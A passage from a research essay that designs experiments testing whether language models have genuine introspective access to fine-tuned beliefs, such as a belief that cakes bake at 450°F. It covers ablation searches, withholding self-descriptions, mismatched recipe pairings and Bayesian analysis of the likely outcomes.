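| Ascribes beliefs to others | 88 | 87 | 80 | 88 | 40 |

The scores after the ablation look like the inner-sense pattern. Sampling error can't explain a fall from 87 to 25, but the tests might have missed some damage, or the model might still ascribe beliefs to itself in a way that no task revealed. To estimate these risks, the researcher tests the procedure on 100 models for which the right verdict is known. In 50 of them, the ablation removes a report that everyone agrees is separate from the state it describes, such as the neuron reports that Tang and colleagues trained. In the other 50, it has a different effect, such as suppressing a particular phrasing or slightly impairing reasoning.

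| Verdict of the tests | Selective loss (50 models) | No selective loss (50 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: the self-reports collapse and every other ability passes | 40 | 1 |
| Ambiguous: the same, but one other ability falls by about 2 points | 8 | 4 |
| Anything else | 2 | 45 |

The next step is to decide how likely the search was to find a real selective loss of self-ascription if each theory is true. On the constitutive view, the probability is 0. On the inner-sense view, suppose it is 30%, since the detector may be spread too widely to find. If the model is self-blind, suppose it is 5%, because a component might store only the assumption that the model believes what is correct. The tests give a clean verdict in 80% of cases with a selective loss and 2% of cases without one, so the probability of a clean verdict is

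- inner sense: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.254
- self-blindness: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.059
- constitutive view: 0 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.020.

The likelihood ratio of inner sense to the constitutive view is 0.254 / 0.020, or 12.7, so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give inner sense a probability of 93%. The ratio of inner sense to self-blindness is only 4.3. Byrne's account of transparency also allows a selective loss, so the result would be stronger evidence against Shoemaker than for a detector.

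Suppose everything is the same except that the score for belief revision falls from 84 to 82. Given the margin of error, the real fall could be anywhere between about 0.5 and 3.5 points, so it might exceed the agreed limit, and the verdict is ambiguous. The probability of this verdict is 0.30 × 0.16 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.104 on the inner-sense view and 0.08 on the constitutive view, a ratio of 1.3. The probability of inner sense rises from 50% to only 57%. Losing one more point in belief revision removes nearly all of the evidence, because slightly damaged models often produce the same pattern.

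With 3,000 items, the margin would shrink to 0.7 points, and a measured fall of 2 points would pass.

More questions can't fix one weakness of the clean verdict. One wrong verdict among 50 models is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%, which would lower the ratio from 12.7 to 3.4. Beyond a certain point, the researcher should therefore spend money on more models with known answers instead of more questions. Those models must also resemble what the search is likely to find, and this is the hardest part of the experiment to get right.

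### Withholding self-descriptions from the training data

A third experiment tests whether the model needs to see its own behaviour before it can report a new belief. The researcher gives an assistant the 450°F belief by training it on documents that never mention that model. As in the earlier fine-tuning design, some documents say that AI assistants still recommend 350°F, so a model that assumes it is like other assistants will misreport its belief.

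The filter should remove everything in the first person, not just sentences like "I believe that cakes bake at 450°F". *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that models trained on reactions alone later picked out the underlying belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and setting. A remark such as "Mine was still raw, but then I'd only set the oven to 350" could have a similar effect.

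In a new conversation, the researcher asks the model what it believes and whether the bakery's rule applies to it. In another, the researcher asks the same questions after the model has written three recipes. The researcher then gives those recipes to an unaltered copy of the model and asks what their author believes.

A self-blind model should report 350°F at first and switch to 450°F after writing the recipes. It should then do about as well as the unaltered copy. On the constitutive view, the model should report 450°F from the start and gain nothing from the recipes. An inner-sense theorist would normally expect the same, but if the inner detector missed the new belief, the model would look self-blind. Testing older, obscure beliefs from the model's original training as well would separate these two possibilities. The detector should still pick those up, whereas a self-blind model would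 have no better access to them than to the new belief.

The experiment can also fail because the training harms knowledge in general. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of its recipes. The model did so 90% of the time, up from 4%, but its score for listing these constraints on request fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its knowledge of the same facts in the third person also fell, from 93% to 36%, so the lower score isn't clear evidence of self-blindness. Experimenters should therefore also ask the cake model what a baker who had read the documents would believe.

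If the model reported 450°F before writing anything, transparency, an inner sense or the constitutive view could each explain its success. But if it kept reporting 350°F while writing code that set the oven to 450°F, and it passed every test of rationality and grasp of concepts, that would count against Shoemaker's thesis.

### Pairing each belief with the wrong recipes

The recipes in a conversation normally match the model's belief, so it is hard to tell whether its self-report follows the recipes or the belief. A fourth experiment pairs each belief with both kinds of recipe. The researcher collects recipes from the 450°F model and the unaltered 350°F model, then inserts each set into conversations with both models, as if the model in that conversation had just written it. For each set, both models then see the same text. The table shows which belief each model should report.

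| Belief | Recipes in the conversation | Constitutive view, or a working inner sense | Self-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 450°F | 450°F | 450°F |
| 450°F | 350°F | 450°F | 350°F |
| 350°F | 450°F | 350°F | 450°F |
| 350°F | 350°F | 350°F | 350°F |

Let s be how often the model says that it believes 450°F is correct. The researcher calculates

effect of the belief = average s of the 450°F model − average s of the 350°F model

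effect of the text = average s with 450°F recipes − average s with 350°F recipes.

In the ideal case, a self-blind model would score 0 points for the belief and 100 for the text, and a model with reliable self-knowledge would score the reverse. Real models will probably fall in between, and the two scores show how much they rely on each source. Lindsey made a similar comparison for intentions by keeping the stray word "bread" in the text and changing only the activations.

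A version of the experiment that uses instructions would test whether a model distinguishes believing something from going along with it. The researcher tells the unaltered model to write recipes at 450°F for a film about incompetent bakers, so that its recipes look like those of the 450°F model. It should still say 350°F when asked what it believes. The instructions must not make the model believe that 450°F is correct. Sutradhar and Roger found that models abandon claims from a prompt more easily when challenged, so the researcher should give the two models only tasks on which their visible behaviour matches.

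The cake model only has to say what it believes. It doesn't have to answer the question that misled models in Singh and colleagues' experiment, which was whether a change had been made to their text or to their activations. However, changing a belief may also change how the model reads the recipes. *Reasoning Models Confabulate* raises this possibility about its own results, where the altered models may simply have misperceived the request. If the 450°F model misread "350" as "450", its self-report would seem to follow its belief but would actually follow its misreading of the text. The researcher should therefore ask each model to copy out the temperature in the recipes.

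To detect a self-blind model that guesses, the researcher can again ask it what another assistant believes, this time giving it only the same recipes. If the 450°F model answered 450°F for an assistant that had written recipes using 350°F, it would be attributing its own opinion to others, and its correct self-reports would be weak evidence of self-knowledge.

### Ranking the experiments

The table ranks the experiments by how well they discriminate between the theories.

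| | Experiment | What it can decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searching for a part that only self-ascription needs | Whether available belief can survive without self-ascription, which the constitutive view denies | Highest: a search, about 100 models with known answers and thousands of test items |
| 2 | Pairing beliefs with the wrong recipes | Whether self-reports follow beliefs or visible text | Lowest: one altered model and a set of copied recipes |
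| 3 | Switching beliefs during a conversation | Whether the model has access that transparency can't explain, though a failure says little | Moderate: several adapters and about 150 trials |
| 4 | Withholding self-descriptions | Whether self-reports need visible evidence, if the filter and the documents about other assistants work | Low to moderate: careful filtering and one round of training |

The easiest experiment should come first. If a model's self-reports only follow the recipes in the conversation, it has no special access to its beliefs for an ablation to remove, so the harder search can wait for a better model.

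All four experiments could be run on open models. Methods already exist for implanting beliefs, grafting them, searching for heads and measuring damage. It would be natural to start with models of at least 7 billion parameters, since Steele and colleagues found that models with 3 billion could not reliably infer what a character believed from what she had seen. Researchers still need the models with known answers, an agreed battery of tests and a demonstration that swapping adapters during a conversation changes a belief cleanly.

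Closed models matter mainly because the evidence that models can detect injected concepts is better for Claude than for open models. If the search found nothing in Llama or Qwen, Claude might still have a detector, and only Anthropic could look for it. Outsiders could attempt the experiment on withheld self-descriptions with closed models that companies let them train, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which researchers have already trained.
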